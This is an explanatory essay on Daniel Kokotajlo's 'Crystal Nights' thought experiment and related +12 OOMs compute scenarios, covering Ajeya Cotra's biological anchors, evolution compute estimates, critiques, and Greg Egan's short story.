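# "Crystal Nights": Daniel Kokotajlo's scenario of evolving intelligence with a trillion times more compute

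## The thought experiment and the story behind the name

"Crystal Nights" is an imagined research project that would create artificial intelligence by rerunning evolution inside a computer. Its builders would simulate a large world, fill it with primitive creatures and breed them for intelligence. Kokotajlo (2021) described it in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* as one of five things AI researchers could build with the ideas of 2020 and a trillion times more computing power.

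Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher, posted the essay on 1 March 2021 on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about advanced AI. It is part of a longer investigation of AI timelines (forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive) commissioned by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with worst-case outcomes from AI. The name comes from a short story by the Australian writer Greg Egan, in which a billionaire tries to evolve intelligence in the same way and it goes badly.

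### The Compute Fairy

AI researchers measure the computation used to train a system in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's player of the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP each. An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten, so "+12 OOMs" means a trillion times more computation.

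In Kokotajlo's hypothetical, a "Compute Fairy" visits Earth in 2016 and makes every computer a trillion times faster. A calculation that would have run for thirty thousand years now takes about a second. The deep learning boom of the next five years still happens, but OpenAI and DeepMind have 10^35 FLOP for a project instead of 10^23. Ordinary industry and university projects get 10^32 FLOP instead of around 10^20. When a commenter brought up memory, Kokotajlo admitted he had forgotten about it and edited the post so that memory, bandwidth and the other ingredients of computing power ("compute") grow by the same factor.

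The fairy has to be magic because the computation would take an impractical amount of energy. Vasco Grilo, a commenter, calculated that a single 10^35 FLOP project would need about 2.8 times all the electricity the world generated in 2022, even at the physical minimum energy for erasing a bit of information and assuming a million erasures per FLOP. Kokotajlo asks readers to ignore the social side effects. Such a windfall might make people take AI safety more seriously or convince them that they live in a simulation, but neither effect would help answer his question.

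He wants to know two things. Question One is what sorts of things AI projects could build in this world. His answers, in rough order of how "fun" (by which he means powerful) he finds them, are these:

- OmegaStar is a game-playing network in the style of AlphaStar, enlarged to the size of a human brain and trained on thousands of games as well as on text, images and video.
- Amp(GPT-7) is a vastly larger successor to GPT-3, with many calls to it organised into a "bureaucracy" that splits big tasks into small ones.
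- Crystal Nights is the rerun of evolution, with the breeders taking every shortcut they can find.
- Skunkworks is automated engineering, in which a program generates designs, tests them in very detailed simulations and keeps improving the best.
- Neuromorph is a simulated brain that starts from a rough scan of a real one, with plausible guesses in the gaps, and that a search process then adjusts until it does something intelligent.

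Question Two is how likely transformative AI is to appear in this world by the end of 2020. Transformative AI, or TAI, is AI that causes a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition doesn't specify how the software works internally or whether it thinks or feels.

Kokotajlo intends Question Two as a vivid stand-in for the drier question of how likely it is that 10^35 FLOP or less would be enough to train a transformative model with 2020's algorithms and ideas. The two questions are nearly equivalent, but Question Two is slightly easier to answer yes to, because many teams get the larger budget and have five years to try things, some of which may be new. In the comments, the machine learning researcher David Scott Krueger made a related point, urging readers to imagine the extra compute going into the automated discovery of better learning algorithms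 as well as into bigger copies of existing networks. If that succeeded, it would count as a yes to Question Two, but it would owe a good deal to ideas that nobody had in 2020.

### The forecast that Kokotajlo was arguing with

The figure of 10^35 matters because of a forecasting model that Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had circulated the year before. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated when somebody would be able to afford the computation to train a transformative model. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Cotra quantified "transformative" as making the world economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubled about every two and a half years instead of about every 25.

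The model combines a requirements distribution with a forecast of affordable compute. The requirements distribution assigns probabilities to the amounts of compute that training TAI might take using 2020 knowledge. The forecast estimates how much compute the best-funded project could afford in each later year, adjusted for better algorithms. The chance of TAI by a given year is roughly the probability that training requires no more than this adjusted amount.

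The second half is mostly extrapolation. According to a 2022 guide to the model by the research group Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, and that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen by six OOMs. She also assumed that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the richest country's GDP.

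The first half is harder, since nobody had trained a transformative model and there was no trend line to extend. Cotra looked to biology for reference points. Three of her six "anchors" suppose a neural network that does somewhat more computation than a human brain, and for these she used a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does per "subjective second", the time in which it handles as much material as a person does in one second. Cotra's central guess for F was 10^16 FLOP. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network, and K and α describe how fast the number of training examples needed grows with P. H is the effective horizon length, which is how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. This is almost no time for guessing the next word, but years if the test is whether an animal reproduced. H multiplies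 everything else in the formula, and Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, so it accounts for most of the spread among these three anchors.

The table gives the weights from Cotra's report and the central estimates from Epoch AI's guide.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training costs about what a brain computes between birth and age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
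| Short horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-scale computation, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback after weeks or years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | Training costs what all nervous systems computed on the way to humans | 10^41 | 10% |
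| None of these | Training costs more than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The three cheapest anchors hold 35% of the probability. The long-horizon and evolution anchors, together with the chance that every anchor is too low, hold another 35%. That leaves the midpoint inside the medium-horizon anchor, at about 10^35 FLOP. Kokotajlo checked this by holding a ruler to Cotra's chart, and said he would be surprised if the share below 10^35 were under 45% or over 55%. So Cotra had in effect answered 50% to Question Two, and with the affordability forecast on top, her median date for TAI came out around 2050. (*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later look back at the model, judges that date no longer plausible.)

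Kokotajlo admired the report and had collected disagreements with it over many readings, but most of them changed the forecast very little. For instance, he thought Cotra was too pessimistic about the price of compute, but putting the faster historical trend into her spreadsheet moved the median only to about 2045. He wrote only about his disagreement over the share of probability below 10^35. He put it at 90%, far enough from Cotra's figure to move the date a long way.

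The weighting of the anchors is hard to argue about directly. Cotra told Filan that it was the "most subjective and fraught part" of the exercise, and that critics seldom disputed the numbers inside an anchor. Instead, they said that the lifetime anchor would obviously work, or that nothing using less compute than evolution would. Kokotajlo avoided this problem by setting the anchors aside and describing machines. A reader who pictures five large research programmes, each with 10^35 FLOP, and still puts the chance that any of them changes the world at about 50% agrees with Cotra, while one who now thinks the chance is much higher should expect TAI sooner than she did.

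According to one commenter, the thought experiment is valuable mainly because it reverses the usual question. Forecasters tend to imagine a technology and then ask how much compute it would need, which assumes that the technology would be a sensible use of that much compute. Someone who starts with a compute budget is more likely to notice an easier way to achieve the same end. This seems right, especially for Crystal Nights, because a team with a fixed budget has every reason to look for ways to do evolution's work with less computation than evolution needed.

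The weakness is that a vivid description can persuade readers without being evidence. Kokotajlo called his approach subjective and "hand-wavy". He conceded to the same commenter that he had mostly described how the systems would be trained and left readers to conclude that they would be transformative, because he had run short of space and energy. He was also uneasy about publishing sketches of powerful AI, but felt better about it because these needed 12 extra orders of magnitude of compute rather than six.

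### Egan's story

*Crystal Nights* (Egan, 2008) is about Daniel Cliff, a billionaire who wants to evolve conscious AI before his rivals create it. He has privately bought the method for making a processor from a single optical crystal, which is far faster than any other processor in existence. In a simulated world named Sapphire, his employee Lucien Crace breeds the Phites, crab-like creatures that can rearrange the simple beads their bodies are made of. When two populations show promise, Crace erases the other ten million Phites on Cliff's orders. Later the two men repeatedly blight the crops and put better food just out of reach, and hundreds of millions of tribes starve before the survivors learn to talk.

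Cliff then makes the Phites immortal, stops them having children and uses software to suppress ideas he dislikes. They soon master the simplified, game-like physics he gave their world, Sapphire. He lets them operate laboratory equipment in the real world, hoping that they will build better computers and one day make him immortal too. Within a day they catch up with human particle physics. They open a pocket universe and escape into it, taking the crystals with them, and the blast burns 60% of Cliff's body. Crace resigns. In his hospital bed, Cliff daydreams about owning a universe and thinks he will need workers in it.

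The story's argument comes at the start, when Cliff tries to hire the AI researcher Julie Dehghani and she turns him down. Her first objection, a practical one, is that AI is a maze and not a highway, and "there's nowhere that speed alone can take us". She says she has all the computer time she needs but lacks insight. Cliff answers that a maze is not a dead end, and that he wrote a maze-solving program when he was twelve. Dehghani points out that such programs fail once the maze gets big.

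This is the dispute over Question Two, thirteen years earlier. Dehghani would answer that question with a low number. Cliff turns out to be right within the plot, because when he and Crace run out of ideas they can test one random mutation after another, and the crystal is fast enough for that to work. But it works because Egan decided it would. Nobody knows how big the maze really is compared with 10^35 FLOP.

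Her second objection is moral. Evolution works through failure and death, and an enormous number of creatures suffered on the way to human beings. Cliff says that part of her job would be to minimise the suffering, which appalls her further. She replies that nobody chose to inflict our ancestors' suffering and that we could not have come about any other way, whereas Cliff would be inflicting it on purpose when a slower method might succeed. He then claims that someone worse will do it if he doesn't. She asks how his project would stop them, and gets no real answer.

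In the rest of the story, Cliff struggles to keep his promise to be kind. During the famines he considers giving the starving Phites a quicker death, but Crace warns him that this would shorten the time in which hunger drives them to try new things. Their suffering is at least a large part of the selection pressure, so he can't remove it and keep that pressure. Cliff tells himself that the Phites feel very little. He changes his mind the night he finds "grief" in an index of their conversations, after the breeding has already given him what he wanted.

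Kokotajlo borrows the story's method and some of its design. In a comment, he approves of how Egan's characters never try to simulate physics accurately, and instead choose rules that are easier to compute and more likely to produce intelligent life. His post does not discuss the suffering. It comes closest when it suggests that breeders could force changes that are "bad for the individual but good for the species", but he suggests this only as a way to save time. He was asking whether such a project would succeed. Dehghani's moral objection doesn't affect the answer to that question, though it matters a great deal to whether anyone should try.

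One commenter did raise it, after reading the story through the link in the post. The commenter wrote that Cliff and Crace barely grasp how much pain they inflicted or that they nearly wiped out the human race, and that only luck limited the explosion to the size of a building. The Phites also still exist at the end of the story, where they think far faster than people do and have good reason to hate their makers.

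## Crystal Nights: evolving intelligence in a simulated world

OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) both rest on the assumption that the neural networks of 2020 would become transformative if they were large enough. Crystal Nights is the plan for a world where that assumption is false. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo supposes that human minds depend on some "special sauce" that artificial networks lack at any size and that nobody knows how to describe. Researchers who can't design it could still search for it through evolution, the only process known to have produced it.

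Kokotajlo later listed ways in which a trillion times more compute might not be enough. One was that the gains from enlarging language models could level off. He thought this would probably make Amp(GPT-7) fail, and perhaps OmegaStar too, but he didn't think it would affect Crystal Nights.

### The design

The simulated world is the size of a planet, with much better physics and graphics than any video game on the market. The first creatures vary widely in body and mind. Each has a virtual genome, a library of code that builds its body and brain. When two creatures mate, their offspring receives some modules of code from each. Creatures that cope well leave more offspring, so the modules that helped them become more common, while mutation supplies new ones. Kokotajlo would let the simulation run for a billion simulated years if necessary.

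An ordinary training run adjusts the numbers inside a network whose structure a researcher has chosen. Here the genome also determines the structure, so selection can change how a brain is wired and how it learns. If the missing ingredient is a kind of wiring or a way of learning, evolution might produce it.

As in Egan's story, the physics doesn't need to be correct. A commenter from the aerospace industry at first doubted that anyone could build a good enough world, since engineers lack good data even on how propellant sloshes in zero gravity. The commenter later accepted Kokotajlo's point and noted that humans evolved under one set of physical laws but play video games very well under others.

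### What evolution computed

Cotra's evolution anchor is the obvious first estimate of how much compute Crystal Nights would need. She multiplied the time since the first nervous systems evolved by the computation that all nervous systems perform per second. She based the second number on nematodes, which are tiny roundworms. About 10^21 of them are alive at any moment, and she assumed that each performs about 10^4 FLOP per second, for a total of 10^25 FLOP per second.

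Seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOP per second each, come to nearly as much. But humans were rare or absent for almost all of this history, while tiny animals were probably about as common as they are now, so Cotra treated the worm as the average ancestor. Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, which she rounded to 10^16 seconds:

10^21 creatures × 10^4 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

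In places Cotra uses a billion years, or 3 × 10^16 seconds, which would triple the answer but hardly matters for an estimate this rough. Either way, simulating evolution would take about a million times the budget of 10^35 FLOP. With that budget, the builders could run her worms for about 300 years.

Other people's totals vary enormously, mostly because they count different things. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's 2012 paper *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* gave a range of computer speeds, which Kokotajlo multiplied by the number of seconds in a year to get totals. Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft from a 2023 mentorship programme, collected several more estimates. The blogger Meanderingmoose estimated the compute needed to simulate molecules, allowing one FLOP per second for every atom in ten billion people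 and multiplying by a million to cover other life and the environment.

Ege Erdil treated Earth as a computer with a limited supply of energy. At the Landauer limit, the minimum energy for erasing a bit, that supply would allow about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil lowered this figure by 11 orders of magnitude because one FLOP takes many erasures, real systems use far more energy than the limit, most of the energy does nothing for evolution, and Earth is about a hundred times warmer than the 3 kelvin assumed in the first calculation. That left 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt kept Erdil's approach but replaced the Landauer limit with the energy that a human body, or a human brain alone, uses per FLOP.

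| Estimate | What it counts | Total FLOP | Multiple of the 10^35 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, best guesses | Earth's energy, at the efficiency of a human body or brain | 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37 | 200 and 900 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, upper bounds | The same | 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 | 200,000 and 600,000 |
| Cotra | All nervous systems | 10^41 | 1 million |
| Shulman and Bostrom | Evolution's computation, with very wide error bars | 10^38 to 10^51 | 1,000 to 10^16 |
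| Erdil | Earth's energy, starting from the Landauer limit | 10^45 | 10^10 |
| Meanderingmoose | Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10^60 | 10^25 |

The best guesses in the top row are only weak evidence that Crystal Nights would be almost easy. Ahuja and Schmidt warn that converting energy into FLOP in this way may be fundamentally flawed, and note that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. The bottom row matters even less, since nobody proposes to simulate atoms.

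Ahuja and Schmidt also distinguish the computation evolution performed from the computation people would need to achieve something similar with modern tools. Crystal Nights depends on the second amount, which none of these totals measures. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. By Cotra's figures, the world's nematodes perform that much computation in about two seconds. It's hard to believe that a FLOP produces the same amount of progress in both cases.

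### Looking for a factor of a million

Kokotajlo responds to the shortfall by arguing that evolution is "pretty dumb", so a team of experts should be able to beat it. Cotra gave some reasons to agree. The size of an animal population depends on how many animals its surroundings can feed, and is probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Survival and reproduction are also noisy tests of ability, and breeders could design less noisy ones.

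Kokotajlo estimates the savings from only one shortcut, which is to start with advanced creatures, such as large-brained land animals that reproduce sexually. He thinks this could plausibly save at least one or two orders of magnitude. In a footnote, he adds that the breeders would actually start with small brains and work upwards, but would spend only a fraction of the budget on the small ones. But nobody in 2020 could specify a mouse's brain, so the team would have to evolve one, or start from an artificial network and hope that it can evolve whatever artificial networks lack.

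He would also give the creatures "magic traits". They might respawn several times after dying, or pass parts of their trained brains to their young, whereas real animals learn from scratch. Large brains would need little food, no skull or birth canal would limit their size, and neurons would not break at random or turn cancerous. Inherited learning looks like the most valuable of these traits, because a creature's experience would survive its death.

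Breeders can also do things for a species that its members would never do for themselves. When stags compete to grow the biggest antlers, they all end up worse off and the species gains nothing, so the breeders would stop such a contest early. They would raise the mutation rate, since experiments that harm most of the individuals involved can still benefit the species. They would also watch for species stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse even though a large one would help. In nature, such a species stays stuck until a change of climate or some other upheaval dislodges it, but a breeder can step in at once.

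Breeders could also select for intelligence directly. Kokotajlo imagines monoliths across the landscape that dispense food to creatures that solve reasoning puzzles, and perhaps teach them English. He compares this to dog breeding, which changed wolves much faster than nature would have. But dog breeders worked largely with variation that wolves already had. Breeders starting with creatures that can't reason would have to wait for new variation to appear, and we can learn little from dogs about how long that takes.

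All of these savings except the head start are hopes. If advanced creatures save a factor of 100, the other shortcuts must together save a factor of 10,000. The shortcuts may overlap, because a team that starts with large-brained animals has already skipped much of the time that brains needing less compute would have saved. Kokotajlo later wrote in a forum comment that he wouldn't be surprised if the shortcuts saved six orders of magnitude altogether, but he didn't break the figure down.

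The monoliths also fit poorly with the reason for using evolution, which is that the researchers don't know what intelligence requires. The more they steer evolution with their own puzzles, the more they rely on their own idea of intelligence, and they could end up with creatures that are very good at the puzzles but little else.

A rough calculation, not in Kokotajlo's post, shows how much depends on the starting point. Suppose the team spends all 10^35 FLOP on human-sized brains, at 10^15 FLOP per second each, and nothing on the world around them. Over a billion simulated years, the team could run about 3,000 brains at a time, which would have to include every competing species. Over a million years, it could run about 3 million.

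Over an intermediate period of ten million years, the budget would support some 300,000 human-sized brains. Our ancestors split from those of gorillas about that long ago, so a team that already had something like an ape could run a respectable repeat of the last stage of human evolution. A team that had only worms would need most of the unquantified shortcuts to work.

### The cost of the world

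Those sums leave out the compute needed to simulate the world, and so does the evolution anchor. Nuño Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022), objected that neurons respond to stimuli, so working out what they would do requires also working out what the animal sees and touches. A program that learns Go needs a simulated board as well as a network, but the board takes almost no compute. Simulating a planet might take a great deal.

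Sempere didn't know how much compute the simulated environment would need. Minecraft needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, which is negligible on this scale. A copy of Earth with a complex atmosphere might need far more than any existing supercomputer provides. Misha Yagudin, who reviewed the post, said that an extra 10% would be within the precision of Cotra's model, but an extra factor of ten billion would be "a disaster".

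Elsewhere in her report, Cotra had considered how much computation training environments would need, and thought the AI itwould probably use more than its environment. Her evidence was that game-playing programs used about as much computation as the games they played, and that the programs could still improve by getting bigger. That argument is reasonable for video games but less reassuring for a simulated world that has to support a billion years of evolution.

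Kokotajlo replied to Sempere that if the neurons need 10^25 FLOP per second, another 4 × 10^24 for the environment would barely change the total. Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so this allows roughly 10^10 FLOP per second for each square metre, or 10^12 for each 10-by-10-metre square. That is about one high-end graphics card per square, which he thought was probably enough for detailed physics. The team could also use a smaller planet, and move computing power from empty regions to wherever the creatures are. Sempere was not sure that the squares would fit together so neatly, since things move across the boundaries and the world has to stay consistent even where nobody is looking.

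The calculation also assumes that the project has 10^41 FLOP. With 10^35, it would have a million times less compute, and each graphics card would have to cover a square 10 kilometres on a side. Kokotajlo's reply therefore defends Cotra's estimate of how much compute evolution would take, but it doesn't show that Crystal Nights would have enough to simulate its planet.

A better defence is to compare the compute needed to simulate a creature's surroundings with the compute needed for its brain. A nematode's brain needs about 10^4 FLOP per second, so if every worm had its own graphics card, the surroundings would take a hundred million times more compute than the brains. A human-sized brain needs 10^15, so a graphics card for each would add only 0.1% to the compute. Kokotajlo made a similar point, saying that the worms probably didn't matter much and that the sensible comparison was one card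 per human-sized creature. If he is right, Sempere's objection is serious for the early stages of evolution but minor for the late ones, which is another reason to start with advanced creatures.

The simulation may also need insects, parasites and microbes, since they helped shape human evolution, and a team that simulates only the clever animals would leave them out. This weakens one argument that the world would take little compute to simulate, which is that most of the complexity an animal faces comes from other animals, and a simulation of evolution contains those anyway.

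Ahuja and Schmidt set out to quantify Sempere's objection but couldn't. They spent about five hours on the compute needed to simulate Earth and about 15 on the least detailed world that might produce intelligence. Existing simulations involve far fewer interactions than a living planet, and Ahuja and Schmidt couldn't tell how the compute needed would grow. They also couldn't find a principled place to stop simplifying. A world that contains only what human senses can detect has no microbes, and a smaller planet has fewer habitats and mutations. They noticed, too, that anyone who guesses at a minimal world is no longer estimating what evolution actually took.

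Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a separate worry in the same discussion. Forecasters expect AI training to require fewer FLOP as algorithms improve, but the compute needed to simulate an environment might not fall as quickly. Kokotajlo thought this was plausible but said the opposite was also possible. Shah's point is relevant to when anyone could rerun evolution, but not to whether 10^35 FLOP would be enough with the ideas of 2020.

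### Whether the search would find anything

Even a team with enough compute to simulate a world might run the simulation to the end without producing intelligence. We would find that evolution produced intelligence on Earth whether it does so on most planets with life or on almost none, because only intelligent creatures can ask the question. Shulman and Bostrom discussed this selection effect in 2012, and the forum post *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* applies it to Cotra's estimate. If our ancestors were extremely lucky, one rerun would probably fail.

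Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil tried to estimate how large a correction this calls for, using a model by the economist Robin Hanson. In this model, life has to pass several "hard steps", each so unlikely that a planet would normally stop being habitable before it happened. Hanson estimates that there are about six hard steps, and in his median scenario one expanding civilisation arises for every 10^20 planets.

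Even at odds of one in 10^20, the breeders might need far less than 10^20 times more compute. John Schulman pointed out that many separate attempts are much less useful than a single attempt that lasts many times longer. When n hard steps have to happen in sequence, the chance of completing them all within a time T is roughly proportional to T^n, as long as that chance stays small. With six steps, a run ten times as long is about a million times likelier to succeed, so a run about 2,000 times as long could make up for those odds. Erdil concluded that the correction was probably no more than six orders of magnitude.

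It might also be zero. Hard steps should be spaced fairly evenly through a planet's history, which would put the last one around 300 million years ago. Erdil argued that the abilities relevant to general intelligence all developed within the past 10 million years, much too recently to have been a hard step. On that view, our luck came earlier, and a team that starts with large-brained land animals skips the part of evolution that required luck. This argument depends heavily on Hanson's model, but it is a better case for starting with such animals than Kokotajlo's claim that doing so is worth one or two orders of magnitude.

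Shah gave a more general reason for pessimism in a discussion of Neuromorph. He wrote that engineers don't tend to make things much better than evolution's versions, that the brain is a resource-intensive design, and that reproducing it with current technology might take more than 12 extra orders of magnitude of compute. Kokotajlo answered that these claims were either false or irrelevant, depending on how he read them. In Crystal Nights, the breeders have to find a working brain in fewer trials than evolution took, not design a better one, so Shah's comparison doesn't quite fit. But they do have to design the genome, and evolution had a very good one to work with.

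The objection that seems most damaging to the scenario is about this. In *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022), Jennifer Lin argued that nobody knows how to specify a set of possible designs that contains a general intelligence and is small enough to search efficiently. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise her review, Lin didn't expect the virtual world to be a technical obstacle, although it might take up a significant share of the compute. She was more worried about the brains. Their signals loop backwards as well as forwards in complicated ways, the rules that govern their activity from moment to moment look more complex than those of artificial networks, and their structure changes during an animal's life.

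A virtual genome has to allow for all of this, or at least the parts that matter. If the programmers make the genome too restrictive, no sequence of mutations will produce what is missing, however long the simulation runs. If they make it very general, almost every genome will build a creature that does nothing, and the search could take many times the available compute. Real DNA works through chemistry, which already existed when evolution began, but the programmers would have to design a substitute.

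A commenter on *A review of the Bio Anchors report* put numbers on the disagreement over whether the brain relies on a special design outside the range of current algorithms, which an imitation of evolution would miss even with 10^44 FLOP. Lin seemed to put the probability at about 50% and Cotra at about 10%, while the commenter thought even 5% was generous, given the history of AI and what we know about the brain. Lin agreed that this was a fair description and that the disagreement came down to different intuitions.

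The disagreement is a particular problem for Crystal Nights, because the project is only needed if current networks lack something essential. In that case, its programmers would have to write a genome that could produce the missing thing, even though they wouldn't know what it was.

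## The other four scenarios: OmegaStar, Amp(GPT-7), Skunkworks and Neuromorph

### OmegaStar

OmegaStar is a scaled-up version of AlphaStar, a program that already worked. AlphaStar had about 10^8 parameters, and in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* Kokotajlo compares this to a tenth of the synapses in a honeybee's brain. OmegaStar would be ten million times larger, about the size of a human brain, and would train on all of the roughly 30,000 games sold on Steam, an online shop. It would keep switching between games, because a network that finishes one task before starting the next tends to forget the first.

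AlphaStar took 10^23 FLOP to train, so a network 10^7 times larger would take 10^30 FLOP for the same amount of play. Kokotajlo treats this as an upper limit, because larger networks usually need less data to reach a given level. Thirty thousand games at 10^30 FLOP each come to 3 × 10^34, nearly a third of the budget. Kokotajlo wrote 10^34 and called it a tenth, but the plan still fits easily at the higher figure.

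OmegaStar would use the remainder to read the whole internet and learn to predict the next word, a hidden piece of an image or the next part of a video. This adds little to the compute needed. Kokotajlo cites an estimate by the writer Gwern that a brain-sized language model would match people at guessing the next word after about 10^30 FLOP. Finally, billions of people would chat with OmegaStar, and it would learn to keep them engaged.

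Kokotajlo hopes that a network this big would learn general skills instead of 30,000 separate ones, though he only says "maybe". Some people he consulted worried that enlarging a network like AlphaStar's could make it worse, because the training signal can fade as it passes through the network. In *Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”*, written with Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret, Adam Shimi raised the concern that people would become the bottleneck if they had to define rewards by hand for every game. The reviewers found that AlphaStar had learned from recordings of human players, which they thought solved at least part of the problem.

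### Amp(GPT-7)

Amp begins with GPT-7, an imaginary language model with 10^17 parameters, trained on 10^17 data points from the world's text, audio and video. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per data point, or 6 × 10^34 FLOP in total, although Kokotajlo again wrote 10^34.

The public then builds a library of functions. Most are prompts that make GPT-7 do one small job, such as splitting a vague question into precise ones or scoring a text for accuracy. Others search the web, click on a link or train a new copy of GPT-7 on fresh data. Further training on the library teaches GPT-7 to use these functions and write new ones.

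A "bureaucracy" is a set of functions that call one another. For example, one function could pick out the factual claims in an article, another could write a search query for each, and a third could compare the results with the claims. An article-writing function could then call this fact-checker as one of its steps. The largest bureaucracies would be agents that make plans, leave notes for themselves and pass along a file stating their goals.

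Kokotajlo would run 50,000 of these bureaucracies for 10^8 calls each, copy the best with variations, and repeat this for 50,000 generations. If each call is one second of thought, a run lasts about three years. His sum was:

50,000 × 50,000 × 10^8 calls × 10^17 parameters × 6 FLOP = 1.5 × 10^35 FLOP

Adding the compute for training brings the total to about twice the budget. But a commenter pointed out that the six FLOP include adjusting the network, and that running it takes only two. Kokotajlo accepted the correction, which lowers the compute for breeding to 5 × 10^34 FLOP and the project's total to 1.1 × 10^35, close enough to the budget.

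The commenter's other correction is more serious. The calculation assumes that each call handles only one token (a word or part of a word), but almost any useful call would need many more. At 1,000 tokens per call, the breeding would take 500 times the compute budget. After training GPT-7, the team would have enough compute left for only about 1,400 bureaucracies for 1,400 generations. That might be plenty, but the post gives readers no way to judge.

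Shimi asks in a review why the model should be GPT-7 and not GPT-8 or GPT-9. Extrapolating from GPT-3 makes sense for tasks at which bigger models had already improved a lot, but it doesn't assure us of success at tasks on which GPT-3 had made no progress. Kokotajlo didn't say which kind of task his bureaucracies would depend on.

### Skunkworks and Neuromorph

Skunkworks extends a method that NASA had used. Engineers had a program generate antenna designs for a small spacecraft, simulate them and vary the best. A pair of the evolved antennas reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a pair of the contractor's, and designing and building them took three person-months instead of five. Kokotajlo would make engineering simulations a million times more detailed and test 1,000 variants of a design over 1,000 generations. That multiplies to a trillion times more computation, which matches the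 increase in compute, so the search would take as long as one ordinary simulation takes now.

Kokotajlo wasn't sure that Skunkworks would transform anything, but suggested that it might help design nanomachines or let small states and groups build weapons of mass destruction. Antennas are a favourable case for simulation, since physicists know the equations that govern them. The aerospace commenter's point about propellant is more serious here than for Crystal Nights, because a rocket has to work under real physics and extra compute can't supply missing measurements. Kokotajlo agreed that this could undermine Skunkworks, but argued that simulations good enough to be useful today would become more useful with more compute.

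Neuromorph starts with a scan of a human brain. No scanner in 2020 could record enough detail to copy a person, so the team would fill the gaps with random but biologically plausible guesses, run the result for a simulated year and see whether it learned anything. Simulating one neuron with the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a standard set of equations for its electrical activity, takes 1.2 million FLOP per second. A whole brain needs about 10^17 FLOP per second, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP for a year, which Kokotajlo rounds up to 10^25. With 10^35 FLOP, the team could then try 100,000 brains in each of 100,000 generations, adjusting the wiring and the rules that the neurons follow. He expected that the result might be intelligent but wouldn't be a copy of the person scanned.

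### Inputs without outcomes

The reviewer who praised Kokotajlo for starting from a compute budget was much less impressed by his examples, writing that they describe "inputs, not outcomes" and leave readers to assume that such big numbers must produce something amazing. Skunkworks amounts to the claim that more compute would be useful for engineering simulations.

Amp has the same problem, and the reviewer noted that anyone could have tried a small version with GPT-3. For roughly the cost of training GPT-3, a team could have bred 1,600 bureaucracies for 1,600 generations, running each for a subjective day. If that isn't enough, the reviewer wanted to know what it would fail to achieve and why 50,000 generations would succeed.

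Kokotajlo replied that he could have argued for the outcomes. He reasoned that OmegaStar should be superhuman at games in general, since AlphaStar could beat nearly everyone at StarCraft, and that Amp would combine the strengths of neural networks with those of ordinary software. He would have liked a post explaining why the five designs would work, and would have liked one explaining why none of them would even more.

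When another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, asked how OmegaStar and Amp would change the world, Kokotajlo said both would be able to plan and understand their own situation, and that once widely used, they could automate much of the economy and speed up AI research. Stein-Perlman still found it hard to tell a story in which a game-player did this. Kokotajlo suggested listing the skills such a system would need, then asking whether its training rewards them and whether the network is big enough and trained long enough to learn them.

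This is a good test, and OmegaStar does only moderately well on it. Its training rewards planning in strategy games and persuasion in conversations where it has to keep people engaged. But nothing in that training rewards running a laboratory or a company, so OmegaStar would have to transfer what it learned to those tasks. Amp does better because its bureaucracies practise the kind of work people would want from them.

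### The three-dollar worm

Rohin Shah objected that researchers could already try Neuromorph on the nematode *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. By Kokotajlo's figures, simulating 100 worms for a day in each of 100 generations would take 3 × 10^17 FLOP, which cost about $3 in 2021. Shah asked why no one had produced a convincing simulated worm if the method had a good chance of working on people.

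Kokotajlo answered that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron. Every *C. elegans* has the same neurons in the same places, connected the same way, so its genes may give each neuron its own instructions. Human genes can't do that for tens of billions of neurons and must rely on more general rules. He also wasn't trying to copy a particular animal. A 2005 study had used a genetic algorithm to find settings that gave a simulated worm some wormlike behaviour, and he thought that might already count as success.

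Shah replied that even if worms were 100 times harder, the experiment would cost only $300. He expected Neuromorph to fail on details nobody had specified, such as how the neurons connect or how signals from outside reach them. He thought guessing would produce gibberish, and searching every possibility would exhaust the budget. Kokotajlo had heard that neural networks "want to work", and thought the search would at least find something as good as an ordinary artificial network of the same size. They discussed a bet, but neither was keen to read the worm research, and they left the matter there.

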